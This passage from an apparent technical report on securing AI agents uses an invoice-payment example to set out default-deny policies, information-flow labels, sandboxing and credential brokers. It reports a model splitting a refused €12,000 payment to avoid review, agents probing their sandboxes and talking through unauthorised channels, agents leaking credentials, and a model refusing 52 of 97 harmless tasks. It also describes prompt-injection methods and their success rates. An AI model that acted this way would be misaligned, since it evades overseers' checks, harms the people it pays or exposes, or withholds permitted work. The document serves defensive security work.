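An agent can easily break the first requirement if it has a command line and a copy of the payment credential, because it can then contact the payment system directly. The enforcement point should therefore hold the credential instead of the agent, so that the agent cannot log in by any other route. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) takes the same principle from computer networks, where a central policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the point that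 enforces it.

The second requirement is hard to meet if the check is a function in the harness and the agent can edit the harness's files. Tran and colleagues propose running a separate program, called a sidecar, next to each agent. The sidecar intercepts every tool call, message and file access. It receives its rules from a control plane, a central service that the agent cannot reach. An administrator of the underlying machine could still alter the sidecar, but the trusted execution environments described earlier would help prevent this.

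The third requirement rules out a language model as the component that makes the final decision, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which calls it will refuse. The cloud provider AWS describes a "security box" that is much like a reference monitor. It is external to the agent, enforces its limits deterministically and covers every interaction with the outside world. But AWS suggests that specialised AI agents might eventually replace some of the deterministic limits. This would make the box more flexible, but people could no longer verify those parts of it.

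The suggestion also fits poorly with the guidance covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. The guidance is by Gee Rittenhouse, an AWS executive, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who say, "The model is never the control." Their top priority is to deny tool calls by default, and they want a policy engine to evaluate each call according to what it touches and what happens if it goes wrong. High-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended if the system's confidence is high.

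Rittenhouse and Johnson apply the same reasoning to data. If the clerk cannot open a contract in the company's normal software, the agent acting for her should not be able to retrieve it either. The system has to filter out the contract before it enters the model's context, because her messages or a stranger's email might cause the model to ignore a system prompt instruction to keep it from her.

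Companies often put the enforcement point in a gateway between their agents and their MCP servers. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier by requiring each web request to name the tool in a header. A gateway can then block `submit_payment` for the query agent without reading the message body. Servers must reject requests in which the header and the body don't match. Otherwise a compromised harness could get a payment past the gateway by naming a lookup tool in the header.

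However, the account and the amount are normally in the body. A server can have simple values copied into headers, but the specification warns against copying sensitive ones because every intermediary can read them. The gateway therefore has to read the body for payments.

### A short default-deny policy

A default-deny policy refuses everything that no rule allows. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

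```
default: deny

allow read_mailbox if
    folder = "invoices"
    and the dates fall within the task

allow look_up_order if
    purchase_order is in the task

allow submit_payment if
    the caller is invoice-agent, acting for a clerk
    and purchase_order is in the task
    and account = the registered account of that order's supplier
    and amount <= €10,000
    and this agent made fewer than 15 payments in the past hour
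```

If the payment server adds a tool for editing supplier records, the agent cannot use it, because no rule allows it. Under a policy that allowed everything except a list of forbidden tools, the agent could use the new tool until someone noticed it and added it to the list.

The limit on the number of payments protects against loops as well as attackers. It also makes it possible to estimate the blast radius, the harm that remains possible with the controls in place. In the worst case, the agent could pay registered suppliers €150,000 in an hour, in 15 payments of €10,000. The finance department might reasonably decide that this is far too much for a task with two purchase orders and lower the limits.

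Rittenhouse and Johnson name two tools for running such policies at scale. Cedar is an open-source policy language developed at AWS. A Cedar request consists of a principal (here, the agent), an action (the tool), a resource (the payment system) and a context (other facts, such as the amount). Cedar denies a request unless at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine that receives the request as structured data and evaluates it with rules written in its own language, Rego. In Open Policy Agent, the policy's author has to make denial the default.

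Neither counts earlier requests on its own, so the enforcement point has to record how many payments the agent has made and include that number in each request. If the enforcement point loses the count when it restarts, the agent can make another 15 payments.

### A harmful sequence that the policy allows

PO-2214 is for €12,000, which is above the agent's limit, so a person is supposed to review it. The agent proposes the payment, the policy refuses it, and the harness returns an error to the model saying that the amount exceeds €10,000. The Model Context Protocol recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct its call and try again. The model then proposes two successive payments of €6,000 for PO-2214. Each call satisfies every condition in the policy, and the supplier receives €12,000 without anyone reviewing the order.

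This can happen without an attacker, through the model's attempts to finish its task. A dishonest supplier could also exploit the same gap by sending the invoice for PO-2209 three times under different invoice numbers. The agent might then pay €24,600 for brackets that cost €8,200.

The company can close this gap by limiting the total for each purchase order. The payment system is the best place for that rule because it also records payments that people made. Leaving the limit out of the refusal would make splitting less likely, but the model could still guess it.

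Other sequences are harder to stop. Suppose the agent can read suppliers' contracts and email suppliers about their invoices. It reads one supplier's prices and mentions them in an email to a competing supplier. Each call is allowed on its own, so a rule that checks one call at a time cannot detect the leak. Detecting it requires tracking where the contents of the email came from. Chu counts harm from combinations of authorised actions as one of the features that distinguish agents from simple chatbots.

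Companies can look for some dangerous combinations of tools before they deploy an agent. OpenAI recommends reviewing tools together as well as separately, and gives the example of an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages outside the company. Rittenhouse and Johnson add exposure to untrusted content, and advise against giving one agent all three. An invoice agent that reads suppliers' emails, knows their bank details and answers their questions has all three. The manufacturer could split it so that the agent that writes to suppliers sees only payment statuses.

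### Whether policies are too rigid or too much work

Many engineers would object that this approach suits invoice payments and little else. An invoice has a payee, an amount and an order number, and the company already keeps a register of suppliers. A general office assistant might have hundreds of tools and receive requests that nobody foresaw. A policy strict enough to provide much protection would also block much of the assistant's legitimate work.

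Tran and colleagues accept part of this objection. Fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from sharing too much with an approved one. For instance, an agent should not include medical details meant for a health application in a restaurant booking. In their design, a classifier sends clear-cut requests to fixed rules and the others to a component that evaluates the context. The sidecar can then allow the action, remove part of the data, refuse, or ask the user. They present this as a reference design for further research, and the component that evaluates context may make mistakes or be manipulated like any other model. It would be safer if this component could only add refusals and requests for approval, and not overrule the fixed rules. OpenAI similarly says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen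 automatically.

Another response is to have a model write the policy. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that does this for each task. The system prompts a model to set permissions for every tool based on the user's request, including limits on the tool's parameters. It uses further prompts to determine whether the result of a tool call might require changes to the policy, and what they should be. Ordinary software enforces the rules, either in a wrapper around the agent's tools or in a proxy between the agent and its model. A rule can also specify what should happen instead of a blocked call.

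This removes much of the labour, and a policy that the model writes before the agent reads any outside content is safe from instructions in that content. But the clerk's request to pay last week's invoices does not mention any purchase orders. If the policy-writing model sees only her request, it has to permit payments in general or wait until the agent has read the mailbox. If it waits, it may read the fraudster's email when it updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may cause Progent to relax its restrictions in this way. A sensible precaution would be to let automatic updates remove permissions but never add them. Additions would have to come from a person or, for the invoices, from software that looks up the purchase orders without reading the emails.

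The same paper criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, which lets harmful text in the agent's answers through. Hand-written policies have the same gap. In the attack on the bank assistant, for example, the harm was a phishing message in the reply to the customer. The paper also notes that hand-written Progent policies are prone to errors. Progent includes a type checker and a tool that finds overlapping conditions, but neither can detect that a policy's author forgot to limit the total for each order.

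In tests of Omega, tailor-made policies stopped every attack. This is good evidence that an enforcement point can reliably carry out a correct policy, but not much evidence about how often companies or models will write a correct one.

The amount of work depends on where a company starts. OpenAI suggests classifying actions by their impact, so that routine work can continue and only unusual effects need attention. The finance department could first write careful rules for payments and changes to supplier records, and give the agent broad permission to look up orders. OpenAI also wants operators to know which rule blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, because people who find the controls too frustrating tend to switch to less supervised tools. If the policy refuses a legitimate payment by the invoice agent, the clerk can simply check the order and pay the invoice herself.

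## Keeping untrusted content from steering actions

Suppose the steel brackets arrive broken, and the supplier's email includes a line, in white text on a white background, claiming that the two companies settled the damage by phone and that the invoice is payable in full. The agent reads the line and calls `submit_payment` for PO-2209 to send €8,200 to the supplier's registered account. The policy allows the call because the caller, order, account and amount all satisfy its conditions, even though the supplier decided that the payment would happen.

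Tran and colleagues point out that fixed permissions take little account of what led up to an action. Developers have responded in two ways. One is to train models to ignore planted instructions and add classifiers that look for them, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. The other is to restrict what untrusted text can influence, on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey planted instructions.

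### Training and classifiers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several probabilistic methods. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of planted instructions to give text from tools less authority than text from the user. They can also mark or encode untrusted text so that the model can recognize its source, a method called spotlighting. Another method is to repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. A separate filtering model can remove suspicious instructions before the agent sees them. Classifiers can also check the agent's output, for example by comparing a proposed action with the user's goal.

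These methods fit into existing agents and let the agent change its plan as it reads. The evidence for them comes mostly from developers' system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The table gives figures from Anthropic's 2026 cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Opus 4.8 in coding, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported those for the general test.

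| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
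| Opus 4.8 | General injection test | 1 | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | General injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | General injection test | 1 | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | General injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

In the general test, run by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

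The number of attempts matters a lot for an agent that reads email, because a fraudster can send 15 invoices as easily as one. The attempts are not independent, though. If each attempt against Opus 4.6's graphical interface had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others an attack succeeded quickly. A company cannot easily tell which kind of scenario its own agent resembles.

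The table also doesn't show a trend in coding. Opus 4.8 is the newer model, and it probably did worse because it faced a stronger attacker. The general test does allow a comparison, and Opus 5 did substantially better than Opus 4.8. Even so, a 2% failure rate is high for an agent that can make payments. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and researchers have broken more than a dozen defences with attacks tailored to them.

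Training can also make a model too suspicious. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a prompt injection benchmark, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. The refusals probably come from runs with an added defence, since the model completed 69.1% of the same tasks without one.

### A plan made before reading

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns this into a working system, CaMeL, by having the privileged model write its plan as a program.

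For the invoice agent, CaMeL would start by giving the privileged model the clerk's request and the tool descriptions. The model has not seen any emails when it writes something like this:

```
for order in orders_in_task():
    email   = find_invoice(order.number)
    invoice = extract(email, ["account", "amount"])
    if invoice.amount == order.amount:
        submit_payment(order.number,
                       invoice.account,
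                       order.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. At `extract`, it sends the email to the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount. The interpreter stores both values without showing them to the privileged model. If the email contains an instruction to send all suppliers' bank details to an outside address, it may well affect the quarantined model's output. But that model cannot send anything, and the program contains no step that sends mail.

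Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which planned branches the program takes, but it can't add new ones. This alone defeats many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined 144 combinations of banking tasks and attacks in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would not normally appear in the plan.

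The plan above still has a serious weakness, because it pays whatever account the email names. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with where it came from and which other values went into it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against a policy. If the policy requires payment accounts to come from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses the call.

### The label rule

Labels of this kind belong to information-flow control, a field of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Each value has an integrity label, trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a confidentiality label, public ($L$) or secret ($H$). The labels have an order, written $T \sqsubseteq U$ and $L \sqsubseteq H$, in which the more restrictive label comes second. If software computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

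$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y,$$

where $\sqcup$ selects the more restrictive label in each pair. A derived value is thus at most as trusted as its least trusted input and at least as secret as its most secret one. With a language model, everything in the context normally counts as an input, since nobody can reliably determine which parts influenced the output.

The secrecy label can also be a list of people who may read the value. When two values are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the agent takes an account number from an email and drafts a reply that mentions both that number and the company's internal price limit:

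| Value | Source | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier | No | Finance, supplier |
| Account number | Extracted from the email | No | Finance, supplier |
| Price limit | Purchasing system | Yes | Finance, purchasing |
| Draft reply | Account number and price limit | No | Finance |

The account number stays untrusted even after the quarantined model formats it. Checking that it is a valid number at a real bank would not make it trusted, because a fraudster's account would pass too. The agent therefore can't use it in `submit_payment`. The agent also can't send the draft to the supplier, who is not a permitted reader. This reader check would also stop the agent from mentioning one supplier's contract prices to a competitor.

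A better plan takes the account from the supplier register. But if the agent finds the register entry with an order number copied from the email, the strict rule also treats the result as untrusted, because the fraudster chose which entry the agent retrieved. The example program avoids this by starting from the orders in the clerk's task.

Even with the registered account, the email still influences whether the payment happens, because the program pays only if the email's amount matches the order. If the interpreter also labels decisions, as CaMeL can, it may refuse this payment. Somebody then has to endorse the untrusted data by declaring it trusted for this purpose. For a new supplier's account number, the clerk might endorse it after phoning the supplier on a number she already had.

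### FIDES and its successors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the same label rule but lets the model choose each step after the previous one instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or ask a quarantined model to process it, without reading the data.

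The model may also open the variable, which brings the untrusted text into its context and changes the context's label to untrusted. From then on, the policy blocks any call that requires a trusted decision. FIDES can reduce the number of blocked calls by restricting the quarantined model to a yes or no answer. For example, a policy may allow such an answer to determine whether to create a calendar entry, because a single bit can hardly carry an instruction. This restriction would not help with the broken brackets, because the supplier only needs the model to answer yes when asked whether the invoice is payable.

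Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if both the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to be sent only to people who are allowed to read it. A company can relax the first policy for a particular argument. For example, it might require a trusted recipient for a message but let the text include a summary of untrusted emails.

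*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA gives its model the labels and policies and requires the model to justify opening a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But the user must notice anything harmful in the email at that point, because the later calls no longer need approval.

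The other 2026 successor, RANDORI, by Garby and colleagues, addresses the problem that generated programs often fail the first time. RANDORI tests its program on invented data, repairs it there, and only then runs it on real accounts. The program may contain endorsements, but the model writes them before it has seen any untrusted data.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Most developers of these systems test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In the table, "checks" means enforcement of the label policies. The completion rates come from runs without an attack. The rates for the tests by Costa and colleagues are unweighted averages across four groups of tasks.

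| Test | Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 84% | 152 |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | Ordinary agent with checks | 42% | 0 |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | FIDES without checks | 61% | 21 |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks | 50% | 0 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking | CaMeL without checks | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
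| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking | CaMeL with checks | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking | RANDORI with checks | 75% | 2 of 432 |

Hiding untrusted data from the model eliminated most successful attacks even when nothing enforced the labels, and enforcing them eliminated the rest. In tests by Costa and colleagues, a simpler defence, in which the model discards tools it doesn't need before starting, allowed 20 attacks, about as many as FIDES did without enforcement.

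FIDES with checks completed about six tasks for every ten that the undefended agent completed, which is a large loss for an office assistant. Stronger models reduce the loss. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, which was better at working with variables. The banking comparison is less certain because it rests on only 16 tasks, each run three times, and some of the CaMeL attack runs did not finish.

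Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair, because a company would not let an undefended agent make payments without asking anyone. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that each system could finish with no human approval. With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA finished 59.1%, FIDES 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call 24.3%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks. If the realistic alternative is asking for approval, labels reduce the number of calls people have to review. This assumes that a call that passes the checks needs no approval for other reasons, such as a mistake by the model.

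Some tasks conflict with the design however good the model is. If the clerk writes "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", the planner can't know the necessary steps until it reads the emails. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a plan too early. On industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. When a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the fixed program continued without detecting the substitution.

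*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because the model has to generate a whole program. These drawbacks seem acceptable for routine invoices, since the steps hardly vary and nobody needs the payment within seconds.

### Wrong labels and lost labels

The zeros in the table depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but companies can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If the manufacturer labels its purchase-order system as trusted but suppliers can type comments into it, an instruction in a comment will reach the planner labelled as trusted.

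FIDES, PRUDENTIA and CaMeL also trust tool descriptions, which the planner has to read, so reviewing and pinning tool definitions remains necessary.

A correct label can also become wrong as software processes the data. Garby and colleagues found such flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program starts with the public value "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change and CaMeL still labels the value public, even though the value now reveals something about the balance. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. An attacker might learn one bit from each success or failure and recover a secret over many retries. RANDORI runs in an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that labels spread correctly. This rules out this class of error, but data can still be labeled wrongly at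 the source.

Labels are especially easy to lose between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent safely retrieved the data, and the coordinating agent safely summarised it. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

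The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately. The receiving agent's planner gets the instruction "send the provided content to the named recipient", while the content stays in a labelled variable. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. None of these runs enforced label policies. The attacks were also fairly weak against some models, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence.

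The invoice agent needs the same separation when it passes a supplier's question to the query agent and when it saves notes for later. If it stores a supplier's claim without its label, it may later read the claim as its own trusted note. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that used ordinary queries to plant entries in agents' memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

### Harmful text that changes only an answer

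Labels work best against attacks that require an unusual action, and are much weaker against attacks that change the content of a permitted one. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to the user. One email can contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Every check still passes, because the agent sends that summary to the correct person.

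How researchers count such cases affects the results. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and reduced the count to zero by excluding attacks that only changed text and those whose actions their policy permitted. These exclusions are consistent with FIDES's guarantees, but a clerk who receives a false summary may still make a bad payment herself.

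In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. RANDORI's plan had endorsed the file's contents, so the payment went through. Without endorsements, the attack failed, but so did the legitimate version of the task. Labels can't distinguish the original file from the replacement, because both come from the same place and contain payment requests. Checking the content can help, for example by comparing the payee with a register or using a trained model to flag suspicious requests.

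Both kinds of defence are therefore worth using. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed FIDES and also uses spotlighting, hardened system prompts and a detection service called Prompt Shields. For payments, the structural controls should come first, because their failures are easier to predict and an attacker cannot overturn a refusal by rewording an email.

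### The rule against combining three capabilities

Many companies will not rebuild their agents around labelled variables. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these capabilities:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

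Willison called the combination of private data, untrusted content and outward communication the "lethal trifecta". Rittenhouse and Johnson also advise against this combination, which EchoLeak depended on. Meta's later version groups changes, such as payments and deletions, with outward communication. An agent that needs all three elements should not run without supervision.

The rule is useful because someone can apply it from a list of the agent's tools, without running tests. The invoice agent breaks it. The finance department could give the emails to one agent that only extracts numbers into a form, and have another agent make payments using the orders and the supplier register. But if the payment agent reads free text from the form, separating the agents gives little protection, for the same reason that boundary laundering works. The form should accept only order numbers, dates and amounts.

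Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with only two of the capabilities can still be dangerous. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can do damage without access to private data. The gym assistant, for example, needed no private data to remove a stranger from a waiting list. An assistant that reads private transactions and strangers' payment descriptions, and can only answer its user, also satisfies the rule, but the attack on Bunq's assistant showed that such an answer can be a phishing message.

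Another objection is that the rule excludes much of what people want from agents. A useful email assistant reads strangers' messages, knows its user's business and sends replies. Under Meta's rule it needs supervision, and a user who has to approve every reply may soon approve them without reading them. Labels allow finer distinctions, so the assistant could answer one person freely but not send them another person's data. For a company without labels, the rule is a good first check on a proposed agent, but it doesn't account for how much harm the agent could do with the two capabilities it keeps.

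## Confining the runtime, network access and secrets

Suppose a supplier sends its invoice as a spreadsheet, and the invoice agent writes a short script to extract the figures. A hidden instruction in the spreadsheet leads the agent to add code that searches the machine for passwords and tries to upload them. The policy check approves the call because the agent is allowed to run scripts, which it sometimes needs for such files. The harm now depends on which files and network addresses the script can reach.

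Confinement, or sandboxing, limits what an agent can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes it as running each component with a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Confinement reduces that damage, whether the failure comes from an attacker or the model's own mistake.

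Deploying an agent does not automatically confine it. OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the machine it runs on. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use AI coding agents do not sandbox them.

### Protecting the host from the agent

The lightest form of isolation is a set of operating-system rules that restrict which files and network addresses a program can use. A container also gives the agent its own view of the files, running programs and network. In both cases the agent shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single flaw in the kernel can be enough for an escape. gVisor reduces this risk with a program that sits between the container and the kernel and handles most of the agent's requests itself. A virtual machine gives the agent a separate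 kernel.

The stronger options can slow programs down. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* says that gVisor hardly slows pure computation but can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can start one with less than 5 MiB of extra memory in under 125 milliseconds, a delay that would hardly matter to an invoice agent.

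A virtual machine can have flaws too, both in the hypervisor and in the software that imitates devices such as disks. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Even an ordinary feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack.

These methods all protect the host from the agent, whereas a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the agent's memory from the host. A company that worries about both risks needs to combine the two kinds of protection.

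| Arrangement | Agent attacks the host | Agent attacks its own controls | Host operator attacks the agent or its controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sandbox, with the controls outside it | Stopped unless the agent escapes | Stopped unless the agent escapes | Not stopped |
| Agent and controls in one confidential virtual machine | Stopped about as well as by an ordinary virtual machine | Not stopped if the agent takes over the operating system | Stopped, apart from attacks on the hardware |
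| Agent and controls in two separate confidential virtual machines | Stopped, with fewer paths to the host | Stopped unless the second machine has a flaw | Stopped, apart from attacks on the hardware |

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) implements the third arrangement on Arm's confidential computing platform. The agent runs in one confidential virtual machine, and a supervisor in another holds the policy, credentials and logs. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk, so it must send every file and network request to the supervisor. The host cannot read or change these requests. Even an agent that takes over its own operating system has to go through the supervisor's checks.

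The supervisor also records the agent's operations in an external append-only log. If an intruder later takes over the supervisor, any change to the older records will be detectable.

On 12 agent tasks, Airlock increased the average running time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and the ledger added another 3.6 seconds. The slowdown was small because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model, but work on the machine itself took about a third longer. Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that approximates Arm's confidential hardware, and their experiments measured speed but not resistance to attacks. Airlock does not prevent misuse of a service that the policy allows.

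### Files, processes and disposable workspaces

The invoice agent needs to read one folder of attachments and write to a temporary one. Anthropic recommends giving an agent only the folders it needs, read-only where possible, and running it without administrator privileges. Read-only access can still expose secrets, because a folder of code may contain configuration files with passwords or cloud keys. Someone has to remove those files before giving the agent access to the folder.

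Limits on memory and the number of processes prevent a faulty script from disrupting everything else on the machine. Anthropic's example container is limited to 2 gigabytes of memory and 100 processes.

These limits help only with programs that run inside the sandbox. IronClaw, an agent system that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* uses as an example, runs tools in a restricted WebAssembly environment when it calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server. A company therefore has to find out where each tool runs before relying on the agent's sandbox.

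Each task can also be given a fresh environment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run every task in its own cloud sandbox, with its own copy of the files, network restrictions and resource limits. If a script leaves a malicious program behind during Monday's payment run, the program disappears when the company deletes the environment. An overlay file system can hold the agent's changes separately until someone inspects them.

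Deleting the environment does not reverse a payment. It may also destroy the evidence of what happened, so the company needs to store the logs somewhere else.

### Network access through a proxy

Egress control limits the network destinations that the agent's environment can reach. In one setup that Anthropic describes, the environment can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the environment that forwards requests to listed destinations and refuses all others. The invoice agent's list could contain only the model service and the servers for mail, purchase orders and payments. The script in the spreadsheet would then be unable to upload passwords to the fraudster's server.

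The company also has to block direct connections at the network level, because some programs ignore proxy settings and an attacker can write a script that bypasses them.

In Anthropic's lightweight sandbox, a program may still manage to reach a host that is not on the allow-list, because the proxy normally checks only the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic gives stronger protection, but the agent's environment must trust its certificate, and the proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including suppliers' bank details.

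The permitted destinations are a bigger problem for the invoice agent because it can send data to any server on the list, and the mail server will forward a message to anyone. Preventing that requires a policy on recipients or the reader labels that CaMeL and FIDES use. The policy still needs the network limits because, as OpenAI notes, an agent with a command line and unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls.

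### Limits on time, spending and shared memory

An agent that cannot finish its task may keep trying, which can disrupt services and create costs. The manufacturer might stop the invoice agent after 20 minutes or €5 of model use. Work by its sub-agents should count towards the same limits, or the agent could exceed them by delegating.

Time limits may also reduce attempts to get around the sandbox. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* examines the July 2026 evaluation in which agents attacked Hugging Face. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join an unauthorised message board. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

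Some of these agents had much larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products offer, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. Letting an agent stop and report that it cannot complete a task still seems wise. If an invoice matches no purchase order, the agent should tell the clerk before spending an hour looking for another way to pay it.

An agent's memory should also be limited, so that one clerk's saved notes don't appear in the context of another clerk using the same agent. The harness should select notes by the clerk's verified identity, because a model that could open any set of notes might open the wrong one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also warns against keeping a sandbox running across users, since the sandbox can carry contamination from one session to another. The company might still want to share some notes, such as a supplier's usual file format. OpenAI recommends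 reviewing persistent context so that it cannot silently redirect sensitive actions.

Agents can end up using a shared service as a common memory, even if no one intended it. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes wrote notes into shared infrastructure, often for their own later use. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they could communicate through the service. A folder that every invoice run can write to could have the same effect.

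### Keeping secrets outside the agent's environment

A credential broker attaches a secret to a request after the request has left the agent's environment. The model therefore never sees the secret, and a script inside the environment cannot find it.

Docker's *Credentials* describes a broker that runs as a proxy on the host. For the invoice agent, the environment would contain a meaningless placeholder instead of the payment token. The proxy intercepts the agent's payment request, which includes the placeholder. If the request matches a rule for the payment server, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

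The proxy can do this only if it can read the request, and most web traffic is encrypted. One solution is a proxy that decrypts the traffic. Anthropic also suggests a custom tool that passes the agent's request to a service outside the environment, which logs in and makes the request itself. Some hosting platforms build a broker into the network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials as requests leave the sandbox.

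A broker works well with short-lived tokens, because it can fetch a new one without involving the agent. If the token is bound to a private key, the broker has to hold that key too and sign each proof.

Brokers also limit the damage from an escape. In Airlock, an agent that found another route to the network would not have the user's credentials.

A credential broker does not stop an agent from misusing a token, since it attaches the token to any request that matches its rules. The rules must also identify destinations precisely, or the broker could send a payment token to the wrong server. OpenAI points out that shutting down the broker does not cancel the tokens it has already issued.

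### Okta's tests of agents with access to credentials

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) of Okta, which sells identity products, tested what agents do with secrets they can access. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, with several underlying models.

In one test, an agent was asked to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It entered its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, in the email field. Neither the user's request nor the form called for these. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions.

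Agents on mainstream models also disclosed secrets. One using Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent a Wi-Fi password over Telegram after its user had given it standing permission to read certain stored passwords. Another, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent a screenshot containing an OAuth token. That test assumed that the agent had full access to the computer and that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. In another test, an agent supplied a token for a test Gmail account and immediately advised the user to revoke it.

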